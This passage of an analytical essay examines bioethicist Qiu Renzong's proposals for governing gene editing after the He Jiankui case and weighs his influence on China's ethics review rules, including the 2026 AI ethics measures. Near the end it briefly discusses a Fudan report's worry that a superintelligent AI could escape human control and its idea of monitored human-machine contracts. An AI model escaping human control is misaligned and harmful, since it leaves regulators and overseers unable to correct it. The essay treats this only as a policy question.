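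Qiu and his colleagues do not specify who these stakeholders are. In *Expanding the CRISPR Conversation*, a set of replies that the magazine printed that autumn, a bioethicist from the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York asked whether they included ordinary citizens, and how anyone would choose them. Two scholars in China complained of a "narrow, elite view". They pointed to the charity for people with AIDS that had introduced 50 potential volunteers to He, and said that nobody had seriously tried to find out what the charity or its clients thought. The criticism is fair, given how much Qiu and his colleagues care about consent. He's offer was meant to tempt people with HIV, who would have known better than any committee why couples accepted it.

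The proposals for registration, early publication, penalties, training, control of conflicts of interest and rules that regulators expect to revise would suit almost any emerging technology, because they do not depend on anything biological. Lifelong monitoring of the children and the ban on implantation apply only to reproductive medicine. Inspectors can oversee embryo editing by watching fertility clinics, because it has to pass through them, but a laboratory that builds a virus by synthetic biology needs no clinic or patient. Three-level review could apply to any discrete project with a protocol, but would be hard to apply to a product that changes every month.

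At the round table, Qiu called for early rules on every emerging technology, which goes further than either text. In *Ethical and regulatory issues in human gene editing* (2020), Lei and Qiu wrote only about gene editing, but the regulatory choices they discussed were general: self-regulation or control from above, transparency or confidentiality, education or punishment.

### Can central rules work where local review is weak?

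The main doubt about this programme is that rules written in Beijing depend on ethics committees elsewhere. Zhang Zhihao also reports a 2018 survey of 324 institutions, which found ethics review bodies at 87.5 per cent of medical institutions but only 17.6 per cent of universities, 5.4 per cent of research institutes and 1 per cent of companies. Zhai was still complaining, as she had in 2004, that many members of existing committees lacked training in ethics. Committees may also be reluctant to refuse a project when their university shares in the profits of its scientists' companies. Qiu told Jia's round table that some people had avoided the health ministry's detailed rules on review for this kind of reason.

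Qiu and his colleagues proposed taking the riskiest decisions away from local committees. Qiu had already proposed in his slides that a panel of experts should review embryo-editing projects a second time, that the health commission should license such work, and that someone should regularly assess the committees' reviews. Li Zhenzhen, an ethics researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Zhang Zhihao that He Jiankui's experiment would never have happened under a multi-tier system, because national authorities would almost certainly have refused it.

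That is too confident, because a man who forges one committee's approval will not voluntarily send his plans to two more. Higher review stops careless and overambitious scientists, but it stops a dishonest one only if clinics refuse to proceed without a national approval that they can check. The three-level system therefore depends on the public registry and the inspections, and the authors were right to propose them together. China has adopted them unevenly. Zhang and Lei welcome the 2023 rules on medical research review, which penalise the use of one hospital's approval for work at another and require institutions to fund their committees, but they note that researchers still only have to file a record, which nobody has to approve. The government's 2022 policy on science ethics, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (translated by CSET), also leaves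 the main responsibility for review with research institutions.

Moving decisions to a higher level does not guarantee independence either, because officials can have interests of their own. The four authors asked who had arranged for He to promote his DNA-sequencing device on state television in 2018. When Cohen asked Qiu whether a government-led inquiry would openly report any official support for He, Qiu said he was not in a position to answer. Qiu did not believe that the government as such was involved, but he could not rule out the involvement of individual officials. He wanted independent experts to investigate and publish their findings.

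He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and advertised a new gene therapy project online to patients with a muscle-wasting disease. He stopped only after a public meeting in February 2023 led Chinese media to challenge him. On 2 March, more than 200 scholars met in Beijing, with Qiu among the keynote speakers. In a joint statement, given in *Chinese academic community speaks out on He Jiankui again* (Zhai 2023), they asked regulators to investigate He Jiankui's new activities and to be more open about how they handle such cases. According to Zhang and Lei, most Chinese scientists and bioethicists still did not know the details of his sentence or what restrictions he was under.

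## How much has he influenced Chinese AI rules and debate?

Between 2019 and 2026 the Chinese government extended ethics review from medicine to science and technology in general, and then wrote separate rules for AI. Many of the changes resemble what Qiu and his colleagues had asked for. There is some evidence that the group influenced the medical rules, but very little that it influenced the AI rules.

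### From medicine to AI

The government began by creating a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission to coordinate the work. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, lists the plan for the commission among the policies issued since 2019, and Zhang and Lei date its founding to 2020.

The government's policy on science ethics, the Opinions, followed in March 2022, issued jointly by the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. "Ethics first" is the first of five requirements in the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Opinions identify AI, life science and medicine as fields that need ethics committees, detailed standards and possibly new laws. They also require the commission to list high-risk activities, which researchers must register.

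Lawyers at Han Kun thought these early documents were too general to act on. More practical rules followed in 2023. In February the National Health Commission and three other departments issued new ethics review measures for medical research, which the ethics commission had approved. In October ten bodies published ethics review measures for all science and technology, which took effect on 1 December. The opening articles of the October measures cover research on people, their data and laboratory animals. They also cover projects that involve none of these but may threaten health, the environment or public order. Such projects can include an AI system whose developers never meet the people it affects.

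Qiu's academy was one of the ten bodies, but this is weak evidence of his influence, because the academy is large and also employs Duan Weiwen, who is much better known for work on AI.

### What AI developers must do

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures for AI in August 2025. Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University, explained them that October in the *Xinmin Evening News*. The final version, still labelled a trial, is dated 20 March 2026 and took effect immediately. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) announced it on 3 April.

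The Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprints the full text of the rules. The head of an AI project that may raise ethical risks must apply to the organisation's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the organisation has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, planned tests and intended users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, must meet. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, refuse it, or ask for changes and review it again. It then checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or stop them.

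Three kinds of work need a second review, by experts whom the government appoints. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the list:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and programs that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings where safety or health is at risk.

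Follow-up reviews of this work take place at least every six months. But a developer may skip the experts' second review if regulators already require registration or approval of the system, as they do for generative AI, and treat ethical compliance as part of that process. This exception could exempt many prominent systems from expert review.

The second review resembles the national panel that Qiu proposed in 2018 for embryo editing. The repeated checks could catch faults that appear only after approval.

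The final text brings the measures closer to research ethics than the draft did. According to Zhu, the draft had five points for committees to examine: fairness, control, transparency, traceable responsibility and staff qualifications. The final text adds human well-being and privacy and puts qualifications under responsibility, which makes six. Under well-being, a committee must ask whether a project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. This requirement is close to one of the two principles that Qiu took from the Nuremberg Code.

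His other principle, informed consent, does not appear in the AI measures. None of the six points requires a committee to ask whether people agreed to have their records used to train a system, though other laws on personal data still apply.

The measures contain no penalties of their own and refer to existing laws on data, cybersecurity and science. It is too early to judge how well the measures work. In May 2026 the ministry launched a pilot programme. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) says it will begin in regions with national pilot zones for AI.

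### Where did "ethics first" come from?

The boldest claim for the group's influence is on Lei Ruipeng's staff page at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC), where she moved in 2023. According to UESTC's *Lei Ruipeng*, the 2019 *Nature* commentary proposed the concepts of "ethics governance" and "ethics first", and the Opinions and other central documents adopted them. If that is right, Qiu, who co-wrote the commentary, helped to shape the policy the AI measures are based on.

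The texts do have much in common. The commentary has "ethics governance" in its title, and its call for rules in advance amounts to "ethics first". Both also contain calls for ethics training, registration and real penalties. Under the Opinions, international projects must also pass ethics review in every participating country, which addresses the kind of problem Qiu saw in the Golden Rice experiment. Ji Haiqing (2022), in *On the Innovation of the Governance over Ethics in Science and Technology*, identifies two priorities for putting the Opinions into practice, both of which Qiu has written about. They are human enhancement and "ethics dumping", in which researchers do work abroad that their own country would not allow.

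But the Opinions' five requirements include "agile governance" and "open cooperation", ideas that also appear in the AI principles the science ministry published in June 2019. An expert group had drafted those principles, and the commentary had come out only the month before. The government had already promised a first set of ethical norms by 2025 in its 2017 AI plan. Chinese policy on AI ethics therefore started before both the gene-edited babies case and the commentary.

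The Opinions go against Qiu's views in some places. They call for an ethics system "with Chinese characteristics", rooted in the country's social and cultural conditions. Qiu was still objecting to the phrase "Chinese bioethics" in 2023, when he asked in a reader's comment on Zhang and Lei's essay whether there was also a Chinese physics. The Opinions also propose to explore certification for ethics committees, and the AI measures encourage certification of ethics management, although Qiu doubts that accreditation improves review. The Opinions forbid discrimination in general but do not mention disabled people, whose protection was one of the commentary's six proposals.

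Shared wording is weak evidence of influence. The government's 2021 ethical norms for AI warn against *jigong jinli*, the expression that the *Nature* commentary used for the culture behind He Jiankui's experiment. But this is an everyday idiom, and the drafters could have used it without reading the commentary. "Ethics first" is more distinctive, but it is also a short and obvious slogan for officials embarrassed by a scandal.

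The scandal may explain most of the resemblance. Xu and colleagues trace the "ethics first" policy to the gene-edited babies case without relying on the commentary as a cause. In medicine, the timing supports their account. Zhang and Lei report that the health commission began revising its review rules within a couple of months of He Jiankui's announcement, before the commentary appeared.

There is better evidence of indirect influence through Lei, one of Qiu's closest collaborators. Lei and Joy Zhang state that Lei gave "a series of expert consultations" while officials were drafting the medical review measures of 2023. This is Lei's own account, but it is specific and makes no larger claim. It shows that she had a say in the medical rules, but not which of her suggestions the officials accepted. It does not cover the Opinions or the AI measures.

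Proving that the commentary changed the Opinions would require drafts that changed after officials read it, or a drafter's account. The published Opinions list only the two general offices as authors. The commentary may well have helped to spread the vocabulary, but the university's claim that the government adopted it goes beyond the available evidence.

Qiu more plausibly had an indirect influence. Zhu points out that China has made ethics review part of its AI rules, whereas the European Union's AI Act does not include it. Chinese medical research already used committees to review projects, and Qiu had spent decades explaining and criticising that practice. He can claim some credit for the model, along with everyone else who helped to build Chinese bioethics, and more than most of them. But his theories did not determine how the ministry adapted the model to AI.

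### "Research participants"

Qiu commented on the medical measures soon after they appeared, in a remark dated 17 March 2023, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences carries on a page of experts' comments. He welcomed the measures as the first in China to call the patients and healthy people who take part in research "research participants" instead of "subjects", the term in earlier rules. He thought the new term recognises their moral status as contributors to science and may make them more willing to help.

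The measures still use the older word in the article that defines the new one. The definition matters more than the name because it covers people whose samples, health records or other data researchers use, as well as those who undergo experiments. In the invented case of the hospital that trains a program on old chest scans, the former patients would therefore be participants, even though they did nothing to take part.

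The patients might still get little protection, because the hospital might avoid the committee altogether by removing their names. Zhang and Lei warn that the measures exempt some research on anonymised data from ethics review, and they fear that this exemption will become a loophole as more research moves outside hospitals and universities.

The general measures of October 2023 also use "research participants". Qiu did not say that he had suggested the term, and the Opinions had already given "participants" in science and technology the right to know and the right to choose. His comment explains and supports a change that was under way, but is not evidence that he caused it.

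### Other voices on AI

Surveys of Chinese AI ethics mention Qiu little or not at all. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), by a German institute that studies China, names four scholars as influential or prominent: Duan Weiwen, Zeng Yi, Guo Rui of Renmin University and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Zeng and Xue sat on the science ministry's committee for AI governance, and Zeng helped draft several of the main documents. The survey cites Jia's round table, where Qiu spoke at length, but does so for Duan's views.

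A single survey is not conclusive, and this one appeared before the Opinions. But it also suggests why a leading bioethicist could have little part in the AI debate. Most developers of medical AI were technology firms, which the existing medical ethics committees did not oversee. In several provinces, those committees also lacked members who understood AI. The 2026 measures address both problems by making companies responsible for review and requiring AI experts on committees.

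MERICS also found that the government and industry had more power over the rules than scholars did, and that the party put political stability above individual rights. That helps explain why systems that can influence public opinion are on the list for a second review. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* summarises one aim of the draft as protecting the "Communist Party-led social order", which nothing in Qiu's principles calls for.

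More recent work has also moved to questions that Qiu has not treated in detail. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in the most important kinds of thought and action, would alter the whole setting of human life. They call this danger "spherical", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's theory of spheres. Duan is one of their advisers, but Qiu is neither an adviser nor an author.

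The Fudan authors keep the duties of medical ethics for AI in health care, including doing good, avoiding harm, fairness and informed consent. Like Qiu, they dislike box-ticking, and they warn that ethical review can decline into "superficial paper compliance". But they regard rules for particular uses of AI as only a starting point, because such rules assume that people can identify the risks in advance.

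The possibility that a superintelligent system could escape human control is a serious difficulty for Qiu's approach. His tentative rules work only if people can still correct their early mistakes, and after such an escape regulators might get no chance to revise the rules.

The Fudan authors propose "intelligent contracts" between people and machines. Software would monitor conflicts as they arise, suspend those it could not resolve, and leave the final decision to humans. But they observe that a state may abandon an agreement it made out of necessity once it becomes powerful enough. They say their contracts would be more positive, but they still need to explain why a far more powerful machine would keep to one. Qiu would probably also object to the method, since he wants ethics to begin with a practical problem and the report begins with a theory of existence.

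### One field or many?

Chinese scholars also disagree about whether the ethics of technology is one general field or a set of specialised ones. The education ministry treats it as a general subject, with bioethics, medical ethics and AI ethics as special branches. Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao (2024) support a general approach in *Chinese Science Bulletin*, arguing that digital technology, AI and the life sciences now form a single revolution whose effects reach every part of life.

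Wang Shuo (2026), in *The Identity Dilemma in S&T Ethics Research*, counted 7,103 Chinese papers on the ethics of science and technology up to 2024, about 60 per cent of them published since 2019. He agrees that problems such as privacy and biased algorithms cross the old boundaries, but he opposes making the field a separate discipline because he thinks this would narrow the discussion. He also recalls that Chinese scholars tried and failed to establish a unified discipline of science and technology studies around 2000. He does not cite Qiu among his 38 references.

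Qiu wants separate regulations for each technology but one general procedure for developing them. The government's rules have a similar structure, with general measures for all research and separate ones for medicine and AI. This seems sensible, because a committee can use the same procedure to review a drug trial and a chatbot but needs different knowledge to judge each.

Qiu and Wang differ more sharply over method. Wang thinks philosophical argument has done too little for policy, and he wants more surveys, case studies, simulations and analysis of social media. Qiu agrees that ethics needs facts, but he doesn't think surveys can replace ethical analysis. One of Wang's own examples supports Qiu's view. Researchers who analysed online reactions to the gene-edited babies found that some people thought it more important for China to lead in technology than to follow international ethical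 standards. Regulators need to know that some people think this, but that isn't a reason for regulators to agree with them.
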